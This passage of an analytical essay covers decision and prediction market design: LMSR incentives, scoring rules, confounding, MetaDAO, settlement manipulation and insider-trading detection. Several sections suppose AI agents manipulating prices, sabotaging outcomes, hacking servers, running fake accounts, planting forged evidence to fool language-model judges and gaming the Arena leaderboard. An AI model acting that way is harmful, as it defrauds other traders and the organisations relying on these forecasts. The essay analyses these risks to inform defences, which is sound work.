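*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a design that keeps the random draw but removes the risk of owing $1,386. Traders buy shares at ordinary LMSR prices. A share in B pays $1 divided by B's selection probability if the company draws B and B succeeds, and otherwise pays nothing. With B at 5 per cent, the agent pays $69.31 for 179 shares that would pay $20 each. Its expected profit is still $38.19 and it can't lose more than the $69.31, but it will lose all of that about 97 per cent of the time.

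The sponsor doesn't need the lottery if it can find a quantity that it will observe whichever plan it adopts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of such a quantity, called a proxy, and using them to choose the action without randomness. For instance, the company could try both plans on a spare server and let agents bet on the results. The quality of the choice would depend on how closely the spare server matches the real one.

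Hiding reports until everyone has submitted can have a similar effect. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, a rule without randomness can reward honesty when agents report simultaneously. Each agent is unsure what the others will report, so as far as it knows, any option could still win.

Another approach is to use a decision scoring rule, which pays an expert for a recommendation and a prediction of how well it will turn out, instead of paying for forecasts of every option. Paying only for accuracy would not work, because the expert would earn most by recommending a plan that is certain to fail and predicting the failure. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) reports that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) proved that a decision scoring rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended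 action.

For example, the company could pay 2r − r² dollars if the recommended plan succeeds and charge r² dollars if it fails, where r is the chance of success the expert reported. An expert that believes the chance is p does best to report r = p and expects to earn p². The expert would expect 64 cents from plan A and 36 cents from plan B, so it recommends A. The company learns which plan is better and how likely it is to work, but gets no tested forecast for the other plan.

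Rubi Hudson, who studies incentives for predictive AI, has proposed a zero-sum game in which two predictors each receive their own score minus the other's. Suppose both know the true chances, the company acts on the higher of the two predictions for each plan, and scores follow the logarithmic rule with b = 100. If one predictor understates A's chance as 0.50, the company still adopts A because of the other's forecast, and the predictor that lied loses an expected $19.27. If it overstates B's chance as 0.90, the company adopts B and that predictor loses an expected $31.12.

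This protection depends on the predictors knowing the same things. In the opening example, the agent already receives its own score minus the score of the previous price, which serves as a rival forecast. The agent profits from choosing B because the previous price reflects so little information about B. Zero-sum pay therefore works better for two copies of one model with the same data than for a market in which one agent knows far more than the rest, although the copies may share errors. The protection also fails if the predictors can collude.

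The Carroll mechanisms proposal is meant to make traders reveal their reasoning. In Brown and McCormick's design, propositions form a network, and traders can bet on whether each is true and on how one bears on another. They also wanted to let traders commit in advance to changing their minds if a particular argument succeeded, but couldn't find a way to do this without exposing the market to damaging attacks. They acknowledge that the LMSR framework has no principled way of turning its prices into decisions, so for now the proposal is a research agenda and doesn't solve the incentive problem.

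### Traders with a stake in the decision

The random draw makes a trader indifferent between plans only if it cares solely about its trading profit. Suppose the vendor behind plan B will pay an agent $1,000 if the company adopts B. Pushing A from 0.80 to 0.50 costs the agent $19.27 in expected trading profit. If this raises B's chance of adoption from 5 to 95 per cent, the agent gains an expected $900 from the vendor. To make the push unprofitable, the company would have to raise b to about 4,700. An honest correction of B could then cost the company about $103,000 instead of $2,197.

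*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* reaches a similar conclusion for agents whose goals include a stake in the decision. Randomisation can't repair their incentives, and the best rule without it is a sharp threshold, which gives the agent a reason to misreport. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) claims to be the first paper in its field to model decisions based on reports from agents who also have competing interests in the decision.

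*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) gives participants a way to express those interests separately from their forecasts. Participants first bet on how each option would affect outsiders. They then buy votes for the options they prefer, at a cost that rises with the square of the number of votes. The votes and forecasts together set each option's probability of being chosen in a random draw. Bets pay out in inverse proportion to that probability, so steering the vote doesn't raise the expected return on a forecast.

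Participants may still misreport their forecasts slightly, but the penalty for doing so can grow with the size of the market while each person's stake stays the same. With two options, the fraction of the best possible total welfare that is lost shrinks at least as fast as T^(−2/5), where T is total welfare divided by the largest value any participant places on an option. If T is 32 times as large, the upper limit on this loss is a quarter as large. When one participant has far more at stake than everyone else, T is small and the guarantee is weak.

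### When a conditional price is not an effect

Decision markets can mislead even if every trader is honest. A conditional contract on plan B estimates how often the migration finishes on time when the company adopts B. The company wants to know how likely adopting B would make an on-time finish, and that probability may differ from the contract's estimate.

Suppose the network is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and only the managers have seen the test results. They regard B as the plan for difficult cases, so they adopt it 90% of the time when the network is faulty and 10% of the time when it is sound.

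| Plan | Chance on time if sound | Chance on time if faulty | True average | Correct conditional price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Plan B is better in both cases, by 15 points on average, yet an accurate market prices it 13 points below A. The price is low because adopting B is a sign that the network is faulty, a problem statisticians call confounding.

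Hanson replies that the gap arises when the decision makers know something that the traders don't. His remedies include letting the decision makers trade, announcing exactly when they will decide, and making a small share of decisions at random. In the migration example, if managers traded on the test results, both prices would reflect those results before the decision.

Making the prices binding keeps the managers' private information out of the decision, but some bias remains. If B tends to win when bad news about the network arrives late, an early trader should still price B lower. This gap disappears by the end of trading if the news has reached both prices by then. Chen and colleagues' random draw also removes the bias, because dividing payments by the draw's true odds gives sound and faulty networks their proper weight. A manager who secretly overrides the draw after seeing the tests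 would bring the bias back.

Futarchy also depends on how people choose its measure of welfare. Hanson's slogan, "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", means that elected officials define the measure and markets predict which policies will raise it. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in 2007 that values and beliefs are hard to separate. Under Hanson's scheme, officials could revise a measure that led to bad policies, but traders would then have to predict the revisions too.

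### Futarchy in practice

In most laboratory experiments on influencing policy, including those by Deck and colleagues and by Choo and colleagues, a person decided how to act on the price. A company that follows prices automatically can't neglect them out of suspicion, as the managers in Choo and colleagues' experiments did, but it also has nobody who can ignore a price that looks wrong.

The best-known working futarchy is MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023 on the Solana blockchain. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is run largely by software, and most DAOs let token holders vote on decisions. A problem with such votes is that a few participants can control them. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, cites a study of 21 DAOs which found that fewer than ten token holders or delegates controlled a majority in 17 of them.

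For each proposal, MetaDAO opens two markets in its own token, META. Trades in the "pass" market count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the "fail" market count only if it fails. If the price is higher in the "pass" market, the software carries out the proposal. In one case reported by CoinDesk (2024), META traded at $435 in the "pass" market and $386 in the "fail" market, so a planned fundraising went ahead.

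If the fundraising caused the whole gap between those prices, it would make each token worth 13 per cent more. But some of the gap could be confounding. For instance, traders might expect the proposal to pass only if investors turn out to be keen on META, which would raise its price anyway. The rule is also among those that Othman and Sandholm showed can be manipulated. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* explains that traders make or lose money only in the market that wins, so a trader can move the price in the losing market for free.

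In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, MetaDAO's founder, known as Proph3t, described an attempted manipulation. Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of META at below the market price and, by Proph3t's account, spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal passed, much of it on purchases in the "pass" market. The proposal failed. Proph3t presents this as proof that futarchy resists manipulation, but he has an interest in saying so. The $250,000 also overstates the cost of the attempt, because the "pass" market purchases would have been cancelled when the proposal failed. The attack was also easy to spot, since a sale below market price plainly takes value from the other holders.

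Traders have also rejected a token purchase by the investment firm Pantera Capital, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*. BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check* reports that decision markets have liquidated treasuries and destroyed tokens against founders' wishes. These cases show that the markets can overrule powerful people, but we can't judge from them whether the decisions were right.

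MetaDAO compares average prices over the trading period, which makes a last-minute push less effective. But Delphi Digital points out that early prices count as much as late ones, even though most people trade late. If a manipulator holds the "pass" price 10 per cent too high for the first half of the period and others correct it for the second half, the average is still 5 per cent too high.

An attacker can also exploit proposals that promise work in return for payment. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes a proposer who buys whatever sceptics sell in the "pass" market. In its example, the work costs $180,000, and a proposer who doesn't do it loses 3 cents on each token bought. If sceptics sell 10 million tokens, cheating would cost the proposer $300,000, so the proposer does the work. If they sell fewer than 6 million,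 it is cheaper to take the payment and do nothing. If the proposal is rejected, the proposer loses little more than the submission fee.

Sceptics may not bother to sell. A comment in *Votes as buy orders*, a thread on the same forum, notes that nobody has a reason to tie up money opposing a proposal that seems almost certain to fail. If a proposal has a 1 per cent chance of passing, a trader who corrects its "pass" price has a 99 per cent chance of earning nothing. Some bad proposals can therefore be expected to pass. The comment suggests charging proposers 1 per cent of the funds they request.

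MetaDAO also has a human safeguard. Any three of six key holders can cancel or remove proposals, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing*. This could stop an obvious theft, but whether a proposal passes then depends partly on what those people know and want. The sums are still modest. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published by the investment firm Galaxy in October 2026, counts $50.5 million controlled by decision markets across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each.

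### AI agents in decision markets

No published experiment seems to have had language-model agents trade in a decision market. The closest is Maresca's, in which ten GPT-5.2 agents traded in a prediction market whose price was not used to make any decision. In pilot runs, agents with a low tolerance for risk rarely traded and mostly kept their money in the alternative investments, so Maresca left them out of the experiment. Such agents would probably be even less attracted to Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts, which may pay out only 3 per cent of the time.

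*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) tested much simpler agents, which learned by making small changes to their reports and keeping those that increased their earnings. When the market chose an option by random draw, it pooled information from several agents. When it always chose the option with the highest forecast, an agent could earn more by selectively understating one option's chances, but this was hard to learn because understating by too little to change the decision loses money.

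The table of profits above contains the same trap. As the agent lowers A from 0.80 to 0.61, its expected profit falls from $2.57 to −$5.76, and a learner that moves in small steps would turn back. At 0.59, the profit jumps to $38.19. An agent that can read the company's decision rule and do the arithmetic could go straight there. Nobody has tested whether current language models would do this without being told to, but a company should not rely on the difficulty that stopped the simple learners.

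Capability could also help a manipulator identify which option is most mispriced, judge whether anyone is likely to correct the price before the close, and write large numbers of plausible proposals until one attracts no opposition. Capable correctors could read those proposals as easily as the manipulator writes them, but they would still earn nothing for opposing the ones that fail. A submission fee deters mass proposals regardless of who writes them.

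Chen and colleagues' proof assumes no limit on the trader's intelligence, so the random draw protects against a very capable agent as well as a weak one, if the agent trades once, has no outside stake and can't tamper with the draw. A decision scoring rule for a single disinterested expert also works at any level of capability. Simultaneous reporting is more fragile because it works only if agents don't know what the others will report. An agent that can run copies of its rivals' models may be able to predict their reports, and therefore which option will win.

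## Changing the event or the way it is settled

An agent can make its forecast correct by changing the outcome, even though random draws and scoring rules can make honest forecasting profitable. Suppose a large exchange lists the migration contract, and an agent buys 50,000 "yes" contracts at an average of $0.30. They cost $15,000 in total and pay $50,000 if the migration finishes by Friday. The agent profits if it can force that result for less than $35,000, for instance by paying for extra staff.

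Few actions guarantee a result. If an agent buys N contracts at an average price of a, and acting raises the chance of a payout to q, a risk-neutral agent profits on average when

N(q − a) > c,

where c is the cost of acting, including any expected penalty. An action that raised the chance of an on-time finish only to 0.70 would be worth up to $20,000 in the example. An agent that bought its contracts with no such plan can face the same temptation later. If they still have a 30 per cent chance of paying, forcing the result adds $35,000 to their expected value.

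The company would probably welcome the extra staff. But an agent holding "no" contracts would want to sabotage the migration. That is probably easier than adding staff, since one failure can be enough to delay the migration.

Greater capability can lower c. An agent may be able to break into a server, persuade a manager to postpone the work or run thousands of fake accounts for much less than it would cost to hire a team of people to do the same. It can also search thousands of contracts for those whose outcomes are cheapest to change relative to the payout.

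Honest correctors can't remove this incentive, and they may add to it. In an LMSR with b = 100, an agent that moves the price from 0.30 to 0.50 pays $33.65 and profits by $51.08 if it then forces a "yes". A corrector who doesn't know about the plan pushes the price back to 0.30, which lets the agent repeat the purchase and make another $51.08. If the corrector does know, they will buy "yes" too, which makes further contracts more expensive for the agent, but the contracts it already holds still pay $1 each.

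Keeping the market small offers more protection. If nobody else trades, an agent that can force a "yes" when the price is 0.30 can take at most $120.40 from this LMSR. The sponsor would have to raise b to about 29,000 for that maximum to reach $35,000. A small b makes the price easy to distort, but it also makes few outcomes worth changing.

### Traders who decide the outcome

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a game in which two people bet on a result and then determine it. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1. Alice trades first, starting from a price of 0.50, and Bob may trade after her. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. The votes stand for anything the two might do to influence the outcome.

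If Alice has raised the price, her best vote is 1. Bob can also vote 1 and push the price to 1, or he can vote 0 and return the price to 0.50, which is then the correct value. With b = 100, the profits are as follows.

| Price Alice sets | Bob's profit if he votes 1 | Bob's profit if he votes 0 | Alice's profit if Bob takes the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $51.08 | $2.04 | $18.23 |
| 0.80 | $22.31 | $22.31 | $47.00 (if he votes 1) |
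| 0.90 | $10.54 | $51.08 | −$51.08 |

Alice therefore stops at 0.80, and Bob goes along with her. Together they collect $69.31, the most the sponsor can lose, without exchanging a message. When Bob is likely to trade, Alice always chooses 0.80 or 0.20, depending on which signal she thinks he has, and Bob ignores his signal when he votes. The final price matches the outcome exactly, but only because the traders arranged the outcome to suit their bets.

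When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to forecast his honest vote, and her price becomes informative. But in an example with a quadratic scoring rule, where Alice thinks Bob has a 75 per cent chance of having signal 1, they collude unless his chance of trading is below about 5 per cent. The game is a worst case, because Alice and Bob have equal power over the result and lose nothing by voting against their signals.

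### Accurate prices for less predictable events

Defenders of prediction markets can reply that manipulating outcomes does not make prices wrong. Suppose one anonymous agent fully controls the migration and cares only about trading profit. At a price of 0.95, it can buy "no" contracts for 5 cents and sabotage the migration, gaining 95 cents on each. Traders who anticipate this will lower the price. The agent has no reason to prefer either side only when the price is 0.50. It then picks a side at random, so the migration finishes on time in half of cases and the price is a calibrated forecast, meaning that events priced at 50 per cent happen 50 per cent of the time.

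But a migration that would have succeeded 95 per cent of the time now has only a 50 per cent chance, which harms the company. The expected Brier score of a perfectly calibrated forecast has also risen from 0.0475 to 0.25 (lower is better). A calibration check would detect neither problem. The argument also assumes that traders know what the agent can do. If they don't, the price stays at 0.95 even though the true probability is 0.5.

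*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) recommends that exchanges not list contracts that create an incentive to cause the event. This would be sensible for a contract on a fire or an assassination, but it is harder to apply inside an organisation, because the people and agents who know most about a project are often those who can delay it. Excluding them from the migration market would remove the rota agent's incentive to delay the migration, but the market would also lose the agent's information.

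### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change an event even if no trader interferes with the event. Suppose staff who see a high forecast cancel other plans to get the migration done, so that publishing a forecast of r makes the chance of success 0.30 + 0.50r. A forecast of 0.60 then produces a 0.60 chance of success. Researchers call this forecast a fixed point because it is still correct after people react to it.

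An agent paid by the Brier score has a reason to exaggerate its forecast when the forecast affects the event. If it reports 0.60, the forecast is accurate and the expected penalty is 0.24. If it reports 1.00, the chance of success rises to 0.80 and the expected penalty falls to 0.20. The second forecast is 20 points too high, but it scores better because it makes the event more predictable.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that this problem is general. ("Performative" predictions influence the outcome.) Reports that maximise the expected score usually differ from the forecaster's own beliefs after publication, and in the paper's simulations the error was often larger than 5 to 10 per cent. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, a sponsor can design a scoring rule that brings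 the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, which is a forecast that the forecaster still believes after publishing it. The paper also proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

A rule that works in the migration example pays

e^(kr) [1 + k(1 − r)] if the event happens, and e^(kr) (1 − kr) if it doesn't.

The gap between the best report and the resulting chance is then 0.5/k. With k = 10, the agent reports 0.70 and the chance is 0.65. With k = 50, the figures are 0.62 and 0.61. However, the amount at stake grows exponentially with the forecast. Even with k = 10, a forecast of 0.70 puts about 150 times as much money at risk as a forecast of 0.20.

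Competition can also move the price to a fixed point. A trader too small to affect how staff react will sell at a price of 1.00, because the true chance is 0.80. The selling lowers the chance to 0.70, so others sell too, until the price reaches 0.60.

However, a market may have several fixed points, and a manipulator can move it from one to another. Suppose the hardware supplier sends its best crew only if the price is above 0.50 when it checks. The migration has an 80 per cent chance of success with that crew and a 20 per cent chance without it. An agent that pushes the price from 0.80 to 0.20 (with b = 100) would lose $83.18 on average if the supplier sent the crew anyway. Because the supplier withholds the crew, the agent gains that amount on average instead. Once the supplier has checked, 0.20 is the right price, and correctors have no reason to raise it. They have to act before the check,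 so their speed may matter more than the quality of their forecasts.

### Tampering with the data source

Changing the reading that settles a contract can be much easier than changing the event. In April 2026, Polymarket settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris with readings from Charles de Gaulle airport. The Straits Times reported in *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* that the recorded temperature jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes on the evening of 15 April, while humidity plunged. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual.

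*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winning bets of $14,000 and $20,000 on the two spikes. The French weather service filed a complaint for tampering, but nobody had confirmed the cause when the article was written. *Polymarket* (Ta Nea, 2026), a Greek newspaper report, notes that no neighbouring station recorded the spikes and that Polymarket did not reverse the payouts.

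If someone did heat the sensor, the equipment probably cost little compared with the winnings. Polymarket switched to readings from another airport, Le Bourget, but the contracts still depended on one source. Settling on the median of three stations would force an attacker to tamper with at least two.

Public counts of online activity are also vulnerable, because software can generate the activity. Castle, which sells bot detection and so has a commercial interest in the threat, describes a Kalshi contract in June 2026 about whether a singer would top Spotify's US chart. Kalshi paid out when one of the singer's songs appeared in first place. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth. There is no public proof that a trader was behind the streams, but the case shows why an exchange should wait for a source to finish its fraud checks before paying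 out.

AI capability may matter more for another contract that Castle discusses, on which company will have the top-ranked AI model at the end of 2026. It settles according to the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Castle cites a study that ran simulations based on 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred extra votes could raise a model's rank. An attacker has to guess which model wrote each answer, which would be easier for an agent that recognises the models' writing styles. Arena has defences that the simulations may not capture.

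### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

Some contracts settle on a price that traders can move by trading. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at or above its starting level after five minutes. The settlement price combined data from many exchanges, but only from a single moment, so a trader could buy the contract and then buy Bitcoin just before the close to push the price up.

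In their model, one order arrives in the Bitcoin market after the contract trade, and another arrives just before settlement. A manipulator holding the "up" contract does nothing if the first order was a purchase, because the price is already above the starting level. If the first order was a sale, the manipulator buys Bitcoin to push the price back up. The Bitcoin market maker can't tell this purchase from one by an informed trader, so it treats every late purchase as weaker evidence and raises its price by less.

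This hurts honest buyers of the contract. In a market without manipulators, an honest late purchase after a sale returns the price to its starting level, so the "up" contract has an even chance of paying out, but when a manipulator might be present, the same purchase leaves the price slightly below that level. In Dai and colleagues' numerical example, an ordinary buyer still pays 50 cents, but the chance of a payout falls from 50 to 47 per cent.

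The Bitcoin price is also less informative about the asset's value, even though the market becomes more liquid. Part of this harm follows from the model's assumption that a manipulator replaces whoever would otherwise have traded last.

Their evidence comes mainly from the eight weeks after the contract launched on 12 February 2026. On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50 per cent relative to the rest of each five-minute period. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even odds. In those cases, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth otherwise. A move caused by real news would have lasted, so the reversal suggests that traders were pushing the price.

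Dai and colleagues classed a period as manipulated if its final burst of trading, relative to earlier trading in the period, was in the top 10 per cent. When the burst went against a side that the market gave at least a 90 per cent chance of winning, that side lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in normal periods. A large late order can overturn the result whatever the trader's motive, so these figures show that the contract was vulnerable but don't prove intent to manipulate it.

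In the manipulated periods, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. These amounts are uncertain because Dai and colleagues picked out the 821 accounts partly for having made at least $2,000 in those periods, so some were probably lucky. The fact that they broke even in normal periods doesn't rule this out, since lucky accounts would have done the same. The estimated loss to ordinary traders has the same weakness, because that group is mostly the remaining accounts.

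Traders corrected the Bitcoin price much faster than in the TradeSports attacks of 2004, but only after the contract had paid out. More capable traders would have to reverse the push before the close, which depends more on money and speed than on forecasting skill.

A final push can change a contract's result when the price is near its starting level, and a longer contract gives honest trading more time to move the price away from that level. If informed traders place 30 per cent of orders, a final push in the model could change the result 50 per cent of the time after one earlier order, 15 per cent after ten and 7 per cent after twenty. Consistent with this, Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract was associated with only a 7 per cent increase in late trading on Binance, with no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal.

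Averaging the settlement price also seems to work. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, first over 30 seconds and a week later over 60. With the 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth as much effect on the settlement price. Before the change, late bursts against a side with at least a 90 per cent chance of winning had succeeded 27 per cent of the time. Over the next 79 days, they succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, close to the 2.0 per cent rate in normal periods. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the full minute instead. Press coverage of the first version of their study may have deterred some manipulators, but the rule change is the simplest explanation for the drop.

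### Language models as judges

Many questions have no sensor or price feed, so someone has to read the evidence and decide. Language models could do this cheaply. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three models on 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. For each question, the models received the same search results, with up to ten sources, and answered yes or no with a confidence score. Two of the models were DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third is unclear because the paper names GPT-5 nano when describing its methods but GPT-4o in its results tables.

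| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate, then vote | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by only 12 questions. Kota calls this gain significant but reports no significance test. Three judges with independent errors would have reached about 91 per cent by majority vote. The actual judges' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges by the formula for the effective number of forecasters.

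Kota attributes the poor result of debate to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the detailed results don't support this. The models changed only 88 answers during the debates, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, far too few to explain a drop of seven percentage points. Most of the gap was there before the debates began. When all three models agreed in their first answers, they were right 80 per cent of the time in the debate runs and 88 per cent in the voting runs, although the procedure up to that point was supposed to be identical. Some other difference between the runs probably explains most of the drop.

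Agreement was more useful for deciding which questions to send to a person. In the voting runs, split votes were right 58 per cent of the time. The models agreed, with average confidence above the median, on 47 per cent of the questions, and they were right on 97.87 per cent of those. Even so, 12 of these 563 settlements were wrong, and Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions.

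### Accuracy on honest evidence

Kota added no forged evidence, so these tests don't show how the judges would respond to it. The judges' high accuracy is an average over ordinary questions, but an attacker can choose both the question and the forgery. The attacker can also test the forgery on copies of the judges first, just as it could test an attack on copies of a popular trading model.

Some of the errors also suggest that an attacker might not need to forge anything. One question was whether the S&P 500 stock index had passed a certain level. It had, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered no because they found no confirmation. A trader who had bet on "no" might get the same result by flooding the search results with irrelevant pages. Kota suggests letting judges answer that the evidence is insufficient, which would help with questions like this.

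Because all three models read the same sources, a single planted document reaches them all. Kota notes that if it fooled only two, the split vote would send the question to a person. If it fooled all three, nobody would review the result. Suppose a forgery fools each model 80 per cent of the time. It would fool all three 51 per cent of the time if the models judged independently, and 80 per cent of the time if they always made the same mistakes. For an agent holding 50,000 contracts bought at $0.30 on an event that did not happen, the forgery would be worth up to about $10,600 in the first case and $25,000 in the second.

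*The Market Is the Reward* calls for testing AI judges against fabricated and conflicting sources, and for keeping trading separate from judging. A useful test would vary the capability of both forgers and judges, let the forgers revise their fabrications in response to the judge, and measure how much it cost them to reverse a ruling.

Giving the traders and the judge different owners may not be enough to keep trading and judging separate. If traders can run the same model as the judge, they can profit by predicting its ruling, including its mistakes, and the price becomes a forecast of that ruling.

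## Detecting manipulation

Better rules, such as an averaged settlement price, can stop some attacks, but an exchange also has to find the traders who attempt others. The exchange searches trading records for suspicious features, combines them into a score, and passes the highest-scoring cases to investigators.

A case that Kalshi made public in February 2026 went through all these steps. According to KIOS's *Kalshi reveals insider trading case against editor for MrBeast* (2026), an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast traded about $4,000 on markets related to him. The editor won almost every bet he made at low odds, which looked suspicious. Investigators found out where he worked and concluded that he probably had inside information. Kalshi froze his account before he could withdraw any profit, fined him $20,000, suspended him for two years and reported him to the Commodity Futures Trading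 Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. His job was the decisive evidence, because a lucky or very observant fan could have produced the same trading record.

### What the records show

An exchange can see every order, even if it was cancelled, and the account that placed it. On Polymarket, anyone can see completed trades and the wallets that made them, but not the owners' names. Researchers who study conventional cryptocurrency exchanges may have only prices and volumes. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) uses such market-wide data to judge whether trading as a whole looks normal. It doesn't identify individual wash trades, in which one person or group trades with itself to make the market look more active, because that would require account or order-book records.

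Even when account records are available, estimates of suspicious trading depend on how it is defined. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted only trades that a Polymarket account made with itself and trades that two accounts quickly reversed. The median share across 600 markets was 0.97 per cent, which the paper describes as a lower bound.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) used a broader method that also considers an account's trading partners. Each account starts with a score equal to the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed its position. The method then repeatedly averages this starting score with the current scores of the account's trading partners. An account that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.5 if its partners all score 0.1, but stays at 0.9 if they score 0.9 too. This method flagged 13.8 per cent of traded shares. The two studies covered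 different markets and measured different quantities, but their definitions probably explain much of the gap.

### What behaviour reveals

Suppose an agent pushes the migration price to 0.70 and stops. Other traders later bring it down to 0.50. If the agent still believes 0.70 is right, it has a reason to buy again. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, the working version of the study that Galanis cites, used this pattern to identify informed traders in LMSR markets. For each trader they estimated

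change in price = α + β (price found − price last left) + error,

where "price last left" is where that trader's previous trade ended. A trader who always restores its earlier price has a β of −1. Bossaerts and colleagues called traders with a clearly negative β "price-sensitive".

They applied the test to Almanis, a forecasting platform with 2,770 users that ran from December 2015 to May 2017. To check whether price-sensitive traders were informed, they measured how often a price from a market that settled "yes" was higher than one from a market that settled "no", using prices before and after each trade. Trades by price-sensitive traders raised this figure by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while other trades left it about the same or lowered it slightly. Data from four other sets of LMSR markets gave similar results. On average, only 7.3 per cent of the traders in a market were price-sensitive.

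The test shows that a trader has a particular price in mind, which gives an operator some evidence about who is informed without the operator needing to know what any trader knows. But a manipulator who wants managers to see 0.80, and restores that price whenever it drifts, also has a β of −1, as does a corrector who keeps returning the price to 0.50. The test would flag both. It worked on Almanis because the traders it flagged were right often enough to improve prices.

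A trader's record in one market is also a poor predictor of their behavior in another. The most frequently flagged trader was price-sensitive in 64 markets but not in 42 others. When prices are already accurate, the test can miss informed traders because those traders have little reason to trade repeatedly.

Some Almanis users also created several accounts and moved points into one of them to win prizes. Staff looked for accounts that often traded one after another, then checked whether one always gained from the other and compared their IP addresses and creation dates. They decided each case individually.

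### Informed, mistaken or manipulative

A trader who buys heavily just before an announcement may have inside information, a mistaken forecast or a reason to distort the price. Settlement helps separate these possibilities because, over many bets, insiders should make money, while mistaken traders and price manipulators should lose it. But a screen for unusual profits will miss the manipulator who pushes the migration price from 0.50 to 0.80, because that manipulator loses $22.31 on average and looks like a bad forecaster. The screen might catch someone who tampered with the outcome, but their profits would look the same as those of someone who predicted it correctly.

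Much of the recent research on Polymarket looks for unusual profits. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) describe six new wallets that made about $1.2 million by betting on a US strike on Iran hours before it happened on 28 February 2026. Their screen combines a bet's size (relative to both other traders' bets and the same trader's usual bets), its timing, its profit and how consistently the trader backed one side. It flagged more than 210,000 wallet-market pairs. Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* gives these pairs' win rate as nearly 70 per cent and their total profit as $143 million.

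We can't use these figures to estimate how much insider trading there was. Profit is one of the criteria for flagging a bet, so the flagged bets were bound to win unusually often. A 70 per cent win rate is also normal for contracts bought at 70 cents.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, compares this screen with a test by Gomez-Cram and colleagues that tries to separate skill from luck. For each account, Gomez-Cram and colleagues randomly changed which side it had backed in each event, and repeated this 10,000 times. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95 per cent of the random versions. About 3 per cent of accounts qualified. Luck alone could put up to 5 per cent of unskilled accounts above that threshold, so the stronger evidence of skill is that 44 per cent of the skilled accounts qualified again on a separate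 set of events. Nechepurenko notes that the test can't distinguish an expert on basketball from someone trading on military secrets.

It also excludes accounts with few bets, so it might miss an insider who trades once and disappears. Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule for these, which flagged 1,950 new accounts that focused on one event, made large profits and then went quiet. Nobody has reported what share of them were insiders.

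One flagged account made about $410,000, which matches the profit alleged in the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Prosecutors allege that a soldier used classified information to trade contracts linked to the US operation in Venezuela. He has pleaded not guilty. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that a different profile did not flag him because he built up his position more gradually. That profile comes from *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), a report by ACDC, a group that studies corruption data. It identified 152 wallets that had won 97.2 per cent of the time in military and defence markets. ACDC acknowledged that luck could explain some of them, and any search for very successful wallets will find a high win rate.

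Another approach is to score the market instead of the trader. Nechepurenko's leakage score measures the fraction of a price's eventual move that happened before the news became public. If the migration contract opens at 0.50, reaches 0.80 just before the company announces success and settles at 1, the score is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. An insider could have caused the early rise, but so could traders who made good use of public information.

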